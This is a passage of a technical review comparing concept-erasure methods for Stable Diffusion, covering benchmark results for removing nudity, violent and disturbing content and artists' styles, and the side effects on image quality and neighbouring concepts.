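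Moon and colleagues' benchmark covers 33 target concepts: ten celebrities, ten artists, ten fictional characters, and the three unsafe concepts "nudity", "violent" and "disturbing". Each has about 16,000 prompts, most of them written by a language model, and the tests also cover image quality, translated prompts and computing requirements. To measure damage to nearby concepts, the benchmark generates ten photos for each of the 100 dictionary words that CLIP rates as closest to the target, then checks whether the photos show what the word names.

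The table gives averages over the three unsafe concepts, in percent. The middle column is the share of images that Q16 flagged when the prompts asked for the unsafe content.

| Model | Unsafe content remaining | Neighbouring words drawn correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.7 | 60.9 |
| UCE | 60.3 | 57.1 |
| Concept Ablation | 43.8 | 45.3 |
| MACE | 34.4 | 13.3 |
| ESD | 34.3 | 12.4 |
| SLD | 33.9 | 54.1 |
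| Selective Amnesia | 32.7 | 9.7 |
| Receler | 27.2 | 32.7 |

UCE preserved the neighbouring words mainly because it removed so little. ESD and Safe Latent Diffusion left almost the same amount of unsafe content, but Safe Latent Diffusion could still draw nearly nine tenths of the neighbouring words that the original model could draw, while ESD could draw a fifth. Removing this much therefore does not require heavy damage to nearby concepts. Some of the words closest to "nudity" may themselves mean nudity, in which case losing them is a success, but that applies to both methods.

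MACE's low score partly reflects general damage. On ordinary COCO captions, its ImageReward score fell from 0.17 to −1.40, whereas ESD's fell to −0.28. Settings may matter a great deal, because MACE did far better in EMMA, where Wei and colleagues tested safe concepts that look similar to unsafe ones. The original model drew 63.1% of these recognisably, UCE 61.9%, MACE 57.0% and ESD 48.0%. All three edited models still drew at least 92% of unrelated objects, compared with 95.1% for the original, so a test on unrelated objects alone would have missed most of ESD's damage.

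### Colours that move to another object

SEE also tests for attribute leakage, in which an attribute meant for the erased object appears on another object. The prompts name two objects and give one of them an attribute, as in "a blue couch and a potted plant". After the couch is erased, the plant should keep its usual colour.

Before erasure, the model gave the second object the wrong attribute in 35% of images, as measured by CLIP. After erasure, the rate was between 52% (UCE) and 61% (SPM), and three other vision models gave similar results. In one case, attention for the word "wooden" moved from an erased bench to a bird, and the model drew a wooden bird. This fits how cross-attention distributes its weights, since "blue" can gain influence when "couch" loses it. Counting how often the couch or the plant appears would miss this damage, because the couch is gone and the plant is still there.

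### Indirect prompts and bias

EMMA covers 206 concepts: 79 objects, 50 celebrities, 40 artistic styles, 30 logos and the seven categories of I2P. Some of its prompts name the target concept, and others describe it indirectly. To check that the descriptions were clear, Wei and colleagues asked four native English speakers to pick the concept from five options. The speakers chose correctly for 93% of the long descriptions.

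Erasure loses most of its effect on unsafe content when the prompt is worded indirectly. When the prompt named the category, MACE reduced the share of unsafe images from 52.9% to 18.6%, and ESD to 19.5%. With long, indirect descriptions, the share fell only from 39.4% to 34.5% with MACE and to 29.3% with ESD. ESD therefore removed about a quarter of the unsafe images, roughly the same proportion as it removed of the harmless lookalikes. The true reduction may be larger, because the researchers had told ChatGPT to keep the descriptions "fully safe", and some of the flagged images were probably harmless.

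The bias test checks which people a model draws when the prompt doesn't specify. It generates images from a neutral prompt such as "a person walking down a street", along with versions that say "a man" and "a woman". The gender score is

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\text{sim}(I_i^{\text{person}}, I_i^{\text{man}}) - \text{sim}(I_i^{\text{person}}, I_i^{\text{woman}})\right]$$

where sim is the similarity of two images according to CLIP. A positive score means that the model's "person" looks more like its men than its women. A similar score compares white people with Black and Asian people.

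Wei and colleagues conclude that ESD consistently amplifies both gender and ethnic bias, but their figures support this only for gender. ESD's gender score was between 0.007 and 0.014 depending on the kind of target, compared with 0.005 for the original model, while its ethnicity scores were the same as the original's or lower in every case. The rise in the gender score is small, and it almost disappears when they measure structural similarity instead of using CLIP. Erasure may shift who appears in neutral images, but these results don't show a consistent direction across methods.

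### When the person disappears

Both EMMA and SEE leave out COCO's "person" class, the most important neighbour of nudity. Wei and colleagues explain that pictures of objects such as backpacks often include people, which would complicate the scoring, and that classifying people as objects raises ethical concerns. These are fair reasons, but without this class, a good score on everyday objects is no evidence that a model can still draw people after nudity erasure.

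The most direct evidence is still Kil and colleagues' three-way scoring, in which nearly half of the images RECE produced from Ring-A-Bell prompts contained no person. The rate is probably much lower for ordinary portraits, since the Ring-A-Bell prompts were optimised to evoke nudity.

Distorted bodies are harder to count. The closest measure is Moon and colleagues' aesthetic score, for which a model rates each image generated from a prompt for unsafe content. The score fell from 5.10 to 4.86 with MACE and rose to 5.32 with Safe Latent Diffusion. It doesn't measure how often hands or faces are distorted, and an attractive landscape without people could score as well as a good portrait.

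### How much of the damage is avoidable

Newer methods are designed to limit the damage by protecting a list of concepts, confining the edit to part of the model or image, or training on later generation steps. As described in earlier sections, Zhang and colleagues' stricter preservation cut UCE's damage to other objects by nearly two thirds, and training on later steps raised MACE's recognition rate for retained celebrities by 23 percentage points.

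Those two results concern objects and celebrities, but there is also some evidence for nudity and other unsafe content. ESD-x, which confines the edit to cross-attention, had a much higher GRD than ESD-u, but with "nudity" as the target it removed 48% of the nude I2P images in Chen and colleagues' benchmark, compared with 72% for ESD-u. In Moon and colleagues' test, Receler, which uses a small adapter and a mask to limit where it acts, left less unsafe content than ESD and could still draw more than twice as many neighbouring words, though only about half of those the original model could.

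Methods designed to protect other concepts can still damage them. Selective Amnesia penalises changes to the weights that matter most for other content, yet it preserved the fewest neighbouring concepts of any method in that test. A list of concepts to preserve helps only if it includes the right ones. For nudity, these would include swimmers, statues and medical examinations, but MACE's published settings for nudity name no specific concepts to preserve.

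## Erasing an artist's style

Unlike nudity, a painter's style usually appears only when the prompt names the painter, so editing cross-attention can be quite effective. The model can still largely paint in that style, so a detailed description of the brushwork might produce something close, but most imitators won't write one.

It is harder to tell whether a style has been erased than whether nudity has. NudeNet can detect a breast, but a style covers the whole image. Van Gogh's thick strokes and strong colours also appear in the work of painters he influenced, and there is no exact line between his style and theirs. Researchers have used human raters, CLIP and purpose-built classifiers, and the results don't always agree.

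### Thirteen raters

Gandikota and colleagues tested ESD-x, the version of ESD that trains only cross-attention, on the styles of Kelly McKernan, Thomas Kinkade, Tyler Edlin, Kilian Eng and the series *Ajin: Demi-Human*, all of which Stable Diffusion had reportedly imitated. McKernan was one of the artists who sued Stability AI in January 2023.

The 13 unpaid participants saw five real works by an artist next to one other image. They rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the same artist had made that image. The researchers treat this rating as a measure of similarity. Some of the images being rated were real works by the artist or by a similar one, such as Nicky Boehme for Kinkade. The others came from the original model, from ESD-x, or from the original model with either Safe Latent Diffusion or a negative prompt to steer it away from the artist's name. Participants gave about 170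 ratings each, which came to roughly 245 for each kind of image.

| Image | Rating | Rating when the method erased a different artist |
|---|---|---|
| Real work by the artist | 3.85 | – |
| Original model | 3.21 | – |
| Real work by a similar artist | 3.16 | – |
| Negative prompt | 2.22 | 2.44 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 2.00 | 2.50 |
| ESD-x | 1.12 | 2.92 |

ESD-x removed the resemblance to the artist's work most thoroughly and did the least harm to other artists' styles. Gandikota and colleagues say that people rated the original model's imitations higher than similar human art, but the gap of 0.05 is smaller than the margins of error, which are at least 0.15. The original model evidently imitates an artist about as convincingly as a human painter with a similar style does.

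The 3.16 rating for similar artists also shows that a low rating doesn't measure the removal of style alone. If ESD-x had removed only what distinguishes Kinkade from Boehme, its images should have scored about 3. They scored 1.12, meaning almost no rater believed the artist could have made them, so the edit probably removed the genre and usual subjects too. This is likely because prompts such as "Art by [artist]" don't specify a subject. Once the name stops working, the model can draw anything, and a rater who has just seen five Kinkade cottages will reject a city street however it is painted. An artist might welcome such a thorough result, but it may go further than the request required.

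The researchers also used LPIPS to measure how much images changed. Across ten erasures, including Van Gogh and Rembrandt, images in the erased style changed by 0.38 on average and images in other styles by 0.21. They call the interference with other styles minimal, though it is more than half the intended change. LPIPS registers any difference, so many of the altered images may still be good imitations, as the 2.92 in the user study suggests.

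### From one artist to a thousand

Stable Diffusion can imitate more than 1,800 artists, so a developer may receive many requests to erase a style. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues tested UCE, which rewrites the key and value matrices with a formula, on a list of 1,000 artists. They erased the styles of some, set the formula to preserve the rest, and then generated images from COCO captions.

| Artists erased | Artists preserved | LPIPS | CLIP score | FID |
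|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | – | – | 31.32 | 14.49 |
| 1 | 999 | 0.05 | 31.35 | 14.37 |
| 10 | 990 | 0.13 | 31.48 | 15.56 |
| 50 | 950 | 0.22 | 31.22 | 15.10 |
| 100 | 900 | 0.30 | 30.08 | 15.09 |
| 500 | 500 | 0.44 | 21.06 | 72.40 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.47 | 16.79 | 85.48 |

"Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models" concludes that UCE can erase up to 100 artists before it damages the model, but everyday images change well before that. At 50 artists, the images still match their captions, but their LPIPS, a measure of perceptual difference, is 0.22. That is almost the same as the 0.23 the paper reports after erasing nudity with ESD-u.

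The team also looked at artists on neither the erasure list nor the preservation list. Images in these artists' styles hardly changed with 50 or fewer erasures, but they drifted further from the original model's once the number passed 100. The researchers noticed differences in quality after 300 erasures, and at 1,000 the model was losing its artistic nuance altogether. The test can't separate the effect of erasing more artists from the effect of preserving fewer, because each artist added to the erasure list was taken off the preservation list.

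In the same comparison, Concept Ablation erased less as the number of artists grew. This result may be unfair, because Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues limited Concept Ablation and ESD to 1,000 training updates each, or about ten per artist when erasing 100 artists. They set the limit because longer training damaged the models. ESD-x still erased the styles well under this limit, but it changed other artists' images more than UCE did.

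### One hundred artists, scored by CLIP

Lu and colleagues ran a similar test for MACE, which trains a small adapter for each target and merges them. From a database of artists whom Stable Diffusion 1.4 can imitate, they picked 100 to erase and 100 to keep. They generated images from prompts like "Image in the style of [artist]" and used CLIP to measure how well each image matched its prompt. The overall score is the average for retained artists minus the average for erased ones:

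$$H_a = \text{CLIP}_s - \text{CLIP}_e$$

The original model's difference in the table follows from its two published averages. The FID values are for COCO captions.

| Model | Erased artists | Retained artists | Difference | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 29.63 | 28.90 | −0.73 | 14.04 |
| MACE | 22.59 | 28.58 | 5.99 | 12.71 |
| UCE | 21.31 | 25.70 | 4.39 | 77.72 |
| ESD-x | 20.89 | 21.21 | 0.32 | 15.19 |
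| ESD-u | 19.66 | 19.55 | −0.11 | 17.07 |
| SLD Medium | 28.49 | 27.89 | −0.60 | 17.95 |
| Concept Ablation | 29.26 | 28.54 | −0.72 | 14.08 |

MACE lowered the match for erased artists by 7 points and for retained artists by 0.3. The score is the difference between the two groups, so it measures selectivity but can't distinguish a model that erased every artist's style from one that erased none. ESD lowered the match for both groups by similar amounts, so its score is close to that of Concept Ablation, which erased almost nothing.

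A model can also score well on this difference when its general image quality is poor. UCE has the second-best difference, but its FID of 77.72 shows that the quality of its everyday images had collapsed. In UCE's own test, erasing the same number of artists gave an FID of 15.09. As with the celebrities, the most likely reason is a shorter list of concepts to preserve. UCE's own test preserved 900 artists, while this one probably preserved only the 100 retained artists. Image quality also collapsed in UCE's own tests when the lists of artists to erase and preserve were equally long, at 500 each. The teams' settings may have differed in other ways, but a developer who wants to erase 100 artists with UCE should preserve several hundred others.

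MACE's CLIP score fell by 1.83 points on COCO captions, far more than the 0.32 for retained artists. If the retained artists were on MACE's list of concepts to preserve, as the retained celebrities were in the parallel test, the score would probably fall by more than 0.32 for artists who were neither erased nor on that list. Lu and colleagues didn't test such a group.

CLIP scores are also hard to interpret for a single artist. Novello and Tonello erased Van Gogh from Stable Diffusion XL with SPACE, their sparse variant of UCE. SPACE lowered the CLIP score for his style from 33.81 to 30.00, while UCE lowered it only to 33.56. But SPACE lowered Picasso's score even more, from 34.06 to 27.85. Novello and Tonello say SPACE has the best balance of erasure and preservation, though Lu and colleagues' difference, calculated from their figures with the five retained styles averaged, is about 1.3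 for SPACE and 1.7 for Concept Ablation. SPACE erases more of Van Gogh, so which method looks better depends on how much one values preserving other artists' styles.

### UnlearnCanvas

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *UnlearnCanvas*, avoided the problem of vague boundaries by using artificial styles. They collected 20 photographs of each of 20 kinds of object and used Fotor, a photo-editing service, to render every photograph in 60 styles, for a total of 24,000 stylised images. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on these images and trained a vision transformer to recognise both the style and the object.

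The classifier identified the style correctly in 98% of the fine-tuned model's images. When the team tried the same approach with WikiArt, a collection of real artworks, the classifier recognised the style in 85.4% of real test images but only 56.7% of generated ones. Because it missed the style in over 40% of generated images before any erasure, it couldn't measure erasure well.

After each erasure, the classifier checks whether the erased style, the other styles and the objects are still recognisable. Lee and colleagues added newer methods to the benchmark in 2026, and the MACE and RECE results below come from their paper. The table shows the results for erasing a style, in percent.

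| Method | Erased style not recognised | Other styles recognised | Objects recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 98.6 | 81.0 | 94.0 |
| UCE | 98.4 | 60.2 | 47.7 |
| SalUn | 86.3 | 90.4 | 95.1 |
| RECE | 78.4 | 97.6 | 98.5 |
| SPM | 60.9 | 92.4 | 84.3 |
| Concept Ablation | 60.8 | 96.0 | 92.7 |
| MACE | 54.7 | 89.9 | 98.8 |

ESD and UCE erase styles equally well, but UCE does far more damage. Zhang and colleagues tested nine methods and conclude that objects are generally harder to preserve than other styles. When a style is erased, this holds for six of the methods, but the other three, ESD, SalUn and EDiff, preserve objects better than other styles.

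The damage from UCE is surprising, because erasing one artist hardly changed everyday images in UCE's own test. RECE starts with the same edit and preserves almost everything here, so the settings are a more likely cause of the damage than UCE's formula.

In Lee and colleagues' test, two methods that edit the text encoder combined erasing a style with preserving others better than any method in the table. With a broader concept as the anchor, their own method, HiRM, made the erased style unrecognisable in 96.2% of images and kept other styles recognisable in 92.7%. The older Diff-QuickFix scored slightly higher on both counts, at 96.4% and 93.9%. HiRM outperforms it mainly at erasing nudity.

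Zhang and colleagues also tried harder tasks, in which each method had to erase only a combination, such as dogs in Van Gogh's style. ESD removed the combination in 91% of images, but it effectively erased the whole style, which the classifier recognised in only 5% of images of other objects. SalUn preserved the style in 62% of those images but removed the combination in only 42%.

Another test erased six styles one after another, as a developer might when requests arrive over time. Later erasures partly brought back styles erased earlier. UCE's average for retained styles and objects fell from 81% after the first request to 29% after the second. Prompts optimised with UnlearnDiffAtk also recovered erased content, lowering every method's erasure rate to below 60%. Narrow edits may be enough when a user just types an artist's name, but they don't hold up well against someone trying to get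 around them.

### Which judge to trust

MACE ranks first in Lu and colleagues' CLIP test, but in UnlearnCanvas the classifier still detects the erased style in 45% of MACE's images. This may be because a style has no outline for MACE to mask. The two tests also differ in the number of targets, the model and the settings, so the use of CLIP in one and a classifier in the other can't alone explain the different results.

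The classifier is the most reliable of the three within its own 60 styles, and it makes large comparisons easy. Its results are weaker evidence that a style is gone than that a style remains, because a ruined image also counts as a success if the classifier assigns it to another style. UCE's FID in UnlearnCanvas was 182, so some of the images behind its 98.4% success rate may be ruined. The test also measures styles that the model learned from a tidy set of filtered photographs. A real artist's work varies more, and the original model learned it from captioned images scattered across the web.

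CLIP can score any artist whose name it can recognize, without extra training, but no score establishes that a style has disappeared. For example, SPACE lowered the CLIP-based accuracy score for Van Gogh from 100% to 72%. The scores may also reflect subjects such as sunflowers and starry skies as much as brushwork. They can show that Concept Ablation had almost no effect on the styles of 100 artists, but they are much less useful for deciding whether a particular artist's removal request has been met.

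Human raters can answer the question an artist is likely to ask, which is whether people would take the image for the artist's own work. Thirteen raters are too few to settle small differences between methods, and they were unsure even about genuine works. A better study would name a subject in every prompt and ask about style separately from authorship. It should keep the real works by similar artists, which were rated 3.16, because without them readers would not know that a different painter's work can be rated about 3.

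## The same methods compared under one test

Most figures in the earlier sections come from teams that compared their own method with others, each team using its own prompts, detector and settings. Chen and colleagues, who had no method of their own in the comparison, tested 13 variants of existing methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They used the same four prompt sets (I2P, 4chan, Lexica and Template) and 40 generation steps throughout, and evaluated the images only with a question-answering model. They ran each method with the settings its developers recommend.

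In the main test, each method had to erase fourteen target words together: four for nudity ("nudity", "sex", "seductive" and "genitalia"), five for violence and five for horror. Methods that also learn from images, such as MACE and SalUn, received 600 images generated with those words. An image counts as unsafe if the judge finds nudity, violence or horror in it.

The team also trained separate models for each theme. For nudity, they gave the methods that need only text either the single word "nudity" or all four nudity words. The table gives erasure proportions on I2P, in percent. For MACE, SalUn and Concept Ablation, the last column shows results after training on 200 images made with the four words.

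| Method | Fourteen words, all unsafe images | "Nudity" alone, nude images | Four nudity words, nude images |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLD Max | 91.8 | 93.8 | 97.0 |
| SLD Strong | 81.5 | 88.5 | 91.0 |
| Negative prompt | 73.6 | 81.5 | 83.1 |
| AdvUnlearn | 70.5 | 81.6 | 72.1 |
| SalUn | 62.2 | – | 80.9 |
| SLD Medium | 60.0 | 67.9 | 67.2 |
| MACE | 33.1 | – | 65.1 |
| Concept Ablation | 27.5 | – | 46.8 |
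| UCE | 23.3 | 48.6 | 64.6 |
| ESD-x | 10.1 | 48.5 | 42.2 |
| SPM | 6.6 | 6.2 | 7.9 |
| ESD-u | 6.4 | 72.1 | 64.0 |

Steering during generation did best in the main test, and ESD-u came last with 6.4%. On the 4chan prompts, ESD-u produced about 1% more unsafe images than the original model. But Gandikota and colleagues had reported that it removes 83% of nudity.

### Why ESD-u drops from 83% to 6%

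The two experiments differed in their judges, number of target words and definition of an unsafe image. The recommended settings may also suit one task better than the other. Researchers can check most of these differences using the separate nudity models.

The judge is not the main reason. With "nudity" as the only target, ESD-u removed 72.1% of the images that the question-answering model classified as nude. The change of judge, together with smaller differences such as the number of generation steps, therefore accounts for about 11 percentage points. UCE's results agree more closely. The UCE paper reported a 49% reduction in nude images using NudeNet, and Chen and colleagues measured 48.6%. Their judge flags many images that people don't consider nude, but these don't prevent a high score, since SLD at Max removed 97% of all the images the judge flagged.

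Using four words for nudity instead of one lowered ESD-u's score by another eight points but raised UCE's by 16.

Violence and horror make the largest difference. The published percentages imply that the judge found nudity in 986 of the original model's I2P images, violence in 347 and horror in 1,617, so a score for all unsafe images depends mostly on horror. When Chen and colleagues trained ESD-u on the five horror words alone, it removed only 2% of the horror images. A model trained on the five violence words removed 18% of the violent ones. Even with a separate model for each theme, ESD-u would still have scored only about 25%, the average of these results and the 64% for nudity, weighted by the number of images.

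Part of the remaining gap, between 25% and 6.4%, may come from images with several kinds of unsafe content, which count as removed only if all of them disappear. The rest probably comes from training one model on all fourteen words. But a long list doesn't always have this effect. When Gandikota and colleagues trained ESD-u on SLD's twenty terms, it handled sexual content about as well as with "nudity" alone, and the share of flagged images in I2P's category for shocking images fell from 0.52 to 0.16. They used Q16 and NudeNet as judges, and the choice of judge may matter more for horror than for nudity. Chen and colleagues' human annotators found horror in about 970 of the I2P images, while the question-answering model flagged 1,617.

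Chen and colleagues blame hyperparameters, which they say need adjusting for each concept in fine-tuning methods. This can't be the main problem for nudity, because the recommended settings achieved 72%. It may be for horror, but they didn't vary the settings to check. Horror is also harder to capture in a single word. In a small preliminary test with negative prompts, the word "nudity" removed at least 60% of the unsafe images from prompts about each of the other three nudity words, while "horror" removed only 5% of those from prompts about "human flesh".

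The 6.4% is thus a fair result for ESD-u, with its usual settings, on a broad list of harms. It isn't the share of nudity that ESD-u removes. Chen and colleagues didn't publish a separate nudity score for the fourteen-word model, so it is unclear how much of the original effect on nudity remained.

### Disagreements about nudity alone

Published removal rates for the same method differ even when nudity is the only target. The table shows the percentage reduction in nudity on I2P. The first two numeric columns are based on counts of images, and the other three on counts of exposed body parts with NudeNet. A negative number means the edited model produced more nudity than the original.

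| Model | Images, method's own paper | Images, Chen and colleagues | Parts, Lu and colleagues | Parts, Gong and colleagues | Parts, Xiong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-u | 83 | 72 | 83 | 81 | 93 |
| UCE | 49 | 49 | 76 | 71 | 78 |
| MACE | – | 65 | 85 | – | 84 |
| Concept Ablation | – | 47 | −13 | – | 71 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | – | 12 | 21 | – | 31 |

Much of the disagreement about UCE and MACE seems to come from whether researchers count exposed body parts or nude images. Both methods score at least about 20 points higher on the body-part count, because an image can lose some of its exposed parts and still be nude. The image count is therefore more useful to a developer who wants to know how often users will see nudity.

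Results vary even for Stable Diffusion 2.1, a finished model that anyone can download and that needs no configuration. Lu and colleagues and Xiong and colleagues ran it on the same 4,703 prompts with a NudeNet threshold of 0.6, but one team found 586 exposed parts and the other 515. Their counts for version 1.4 were much closer, at 743 and 751. Chen and colleagues found an even smaller benefit from version 2.1's filtered training data. Across all four prompt sets, version 2.1 produced only 4% fewer nude images than version 1.4, and on the Template prompts it produced more.

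The ranking of MACE and ESD-u reverses between the two papers. Lu and colleagues, who developed MACE, found 111 exposed parts with MACE and 123 with ESD-u. Xiong and colleagues, who ran both methods as baselines for Semantic Surgery, found 123 with MACE and 55 with ESD-u. The rankings still differ when armpits, bellies, feet and male breasts are excluded. The first paper's counts are then 27 for MACE and 34 for ESD-u, and the second paper's are 36 for MACE and 21 for ESD-u.

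MACE's totals are similar in the two papers, so the reversal comes from ESD-u, whose total fell by more than half. The drop is too large to be explained by chance or by the kind of variation seen with version 2.1. The two teams must have trained noticeably different ESD-u models, although both say they followed the recommended settings. Xiong and colleagues may have given ESD-u the same four target words as their own method ("nude", "naked", "sexual" and "erotic"). But this explanation is doubtful, because four words worked less well for ESD-u than one in Chen and colleagues' test.

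The reversal also affects how to read Xiong and colleagues' quality scores. They seem to have copied the scores for ESD-u from Lu and colleagues, in which case the scores are for the earlier model, which had 123 detections. If the newer model removed more nudity because its training was more aggressive, it probably also damaged image quality more, but no published score shows whether it did. Xiong and colleagues' table has another error in the row for Receler, where the counts for individual body parts add up to 120 but the stated total is 159.

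Concept Ablation's results vary the most. Lu and colleagues found 838 exposed body parts in their test, while Xiong and colleagues found 215, close to their result for UCE.

The amount of training data can matter as much as the method. SalUn removed 25% of nude I2P images when Chen and colleagues trained it on 20 images, 81% with 200 and 97% with 1,000. With 1,000 images, it was as effective as SLD at Max, but its FID worsened to 23.7, from 18.1 with 200. SelfD, which uses images to learn a direction that steers the U-Net away from the target, rose from 18% to 84% over the same range. MACE stayed at about 65% throughout, so it was far ahead of SalUn with 20 images but far behind with 1,000.

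### MACE's FID of 51

Lu and colleagues reported an FID of 13.42 for MACE after it erased nudity, slightly better than the original model's, while Chen and colleagues reported 51.24. Much of this difference again comes from the fourteen words, but the two scores are also on different scales, because Lu and colleagues used 30,000 COCO captions and Chen and colleagues used 10,000.

SPM's scores help show what is normal on Chen and colleagues' scale, because it removed so little that its images should be close to the original model's. Its FID stayed between 19.2 and 19.4 in every test. The table compares SPM with MACE models trained on each theme separately (200 images each) and on all three together. Higher ImageReward and CLIP scores are better.

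| Model | FID | CLIP score | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPM, nudity | 19.2 | 26.3 | 0.10 |
| MACE, nudity | 21.2 | 23.9 | −0.69 |
| MACE, violence | 17.5 | 24.1 | −0.57 |
| MACE, horror | 20.2 | 23.3 | −0.79 |
| MACE, all three | 51.2 | 16.4 | −1.88 |

The nudity model's FID is therefore only about 2 points worse than normal, and most of the difference between 13.4 and 21.2 comes from the change of scale. Its CLIP score is 2.4 points below SPM's. Lu and colleagues measured a drop of 1.9 points from the original model, using a different version of CLIP. The two papers roughly agree that erasing nudity with MACE makes everyday images match their captions less well.

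The collapse appears only when MACE erases all three themes together, even though Lu and colleagues designed it to merge many adapters without interference. The number of targets can't be the whole reason, since MACE erased 100 celebrities without such damage. But Lu and colleagues constrained the edit much less for nudity than for celebrities. If Chen and colleagues kept this looser setting for fourteen broad words such as "fight" and "disturbing", little would have limited the combined edit. A better setting might avoid the collapse, but a developer would have to find it by trial and error.

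MACE's separate horror model failed, increasing the number of horror images on I2P by about 15% whether it was trained on 20 images or 1,000. Horror depends more on mood than on any one object, so there may be nothing suitable for MACE's masks to outline.

In the main test, ESD-u's fourteen-word edit affected ordinary images while removing almost none of the unsafe ones. Its CLIP score of 24.7 and ImageReward of −0.30 were both clearly worse than SPM's. Chen and colleagues name it the method with the best image quality because its FID of 17.8 was the lowest, but an FID below SPM's suggests that everyday images changed, not that they improved. ESD-u did much better with "nudity" as its only target. It then removed 72% of nude images with almost no measurable harm to ordinary ones, with a CLIP score of 26.4 and an ImageReward of 0.14.

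Even for a narrow target, the wording can affect how much erasure reduces image quality. SLD at Max had an FID of 29.7 with "nudity" as its only term and a better 23.4 with the four nudity words. The longer list also removed slightly more nudity. LPIPS did not reflect these differences in quality. It was 0.49 for both versions of SLD and for the collapsed MACE model, and 0.48 for SPM. Chen and colleagues probably measured LPIPS against real photographs, and that distance is large for any generated image.

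### Results on red-team prompts

Chen and colleagues ran the red-team test on the separate nudity models with 150 Ring-A-Bell prompts. SLD at its Max setting removed 93.9% of the nude images the original model produced, AdvUnlearn 92.1%, MACE 91.9%, UCE 49.5% and ESD-u 44.3%.

The methods rank quite differently on the red-team prompts than on I2P, where MACE, UCE and ESD-u each removed about 65% of nudity. On the red-team prompts, MACE is more than 40 points ahead of the other two. Chen and colleagues suggest that MACE changes how the model understands images, not just text. This is hard to reconcile with MACE's design, which uses images during training but changes only the matrices that read the prompt. A simpler possible explanation is that red-team prompts evoke nudity strongly and so trigger MACE's edit, whereas many I2P prompts lead to nudity without mentioning it. MACE also did better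 on the Template prompts (82%), which insert unsafe phrases directly, than on I2P. But this explanation can't be complete, because UCE scored 81% on the Template prompts and still did poorly on the red-team set.

Xiong and colleagues also found MACE robust on a larger set of 380 Ring-A-Bell prompts. Nudity appeared for 4% of the prompts with MACE, 1% with Semantic Surgery, 56% with SAFREE and 79% with SLD. The SLD figure is hard to interpret without its setting, because in Chen and colleagues' test the Medium setting removed 3% of nudity and Max removed 94%. They describe SLD Medium and AdvUnlearn as the two most stable methods overall, but for SLD Medium that holds only on ordinary prompts.

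These prompt lists are also fixed, and MACE did much worse in tests that used the edited model to search for new prompts. More generally, researchers have repeatedly recovered erased concepts from edited models, so erasure often suppresses a concept rather than removing it.

### Removal, quality and control

The final table gives Chen and colleagues' results for nudity alone. Each row covers a single version of a method, using either four target words or 200 training images, so removal and damage are measured on the same model. SPM is again an approximate reference for undamaged images.

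No method does well on every measure. SLD at Max removes the most nudity on both kinds of prompt and damages everyday images less than AdvUnlearn or MACE, so it has the strongest results here for a company that keeps the model on its own servers. The choice is harder for a model with public weights. Of the other methods, AdvUnlearn and MACE remove the most nudity on the red-team prompts but do the most damage to everyday images, while UCE preserves everyday images but leaves half the nudity. SalUn falls between them, though it needs explicit training images and its results depend on how many are used.

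The methods also differ in training time. On one A100 GPU, AdvUnlearn took about ten hours, SPM took two and a half hours, ESD-u and SalUn took less than ten minutes, and UCE and MACE took about two minutes or less. SLD and negative prompts need no training.

| Method | Nudity removed, I2P | Nudity removed, red-team prompts | CLIP score on COCO | ImageReward on COCO | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
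| SLD Max | 97% | 94% | 25.2 | −0.04 | Anyone who runs the code |
| Negative prompt | 83% | 6% | 25.9 | 0.09 | Anyone who runs the code |
| SLD Medium | 67% | 3% | 25.9 | 0.10 | Anyone who runs the code |
| SalUn | 81% | 74% | 25.5 | −0.09 | No switch, but holders of the weights can retrain |
| AdvUnlearn | 72% | 92% | 24.1 | −0.48 | Anyone who can replace the text encoder |
| MACE | 65% | 92% | 23.9 | −0.69 | No switch, but holders of the weights can retrain |
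| UCE | 65% | 49% | 26.0 | 0.10 | No switch, but holders of the weights can retrain |
| ESD-u | 64% | 44% | 25.3 | −0.13 | No switch, but holders of the weights can retrain |
| Concept Ablation | 47% | 4% | 26.1 | 0.11 | No switch, but holders of the weights can retrain |
| SPM | 8% | 1% | 26.3 | 0.10 | Anyone who can unload the adapter |
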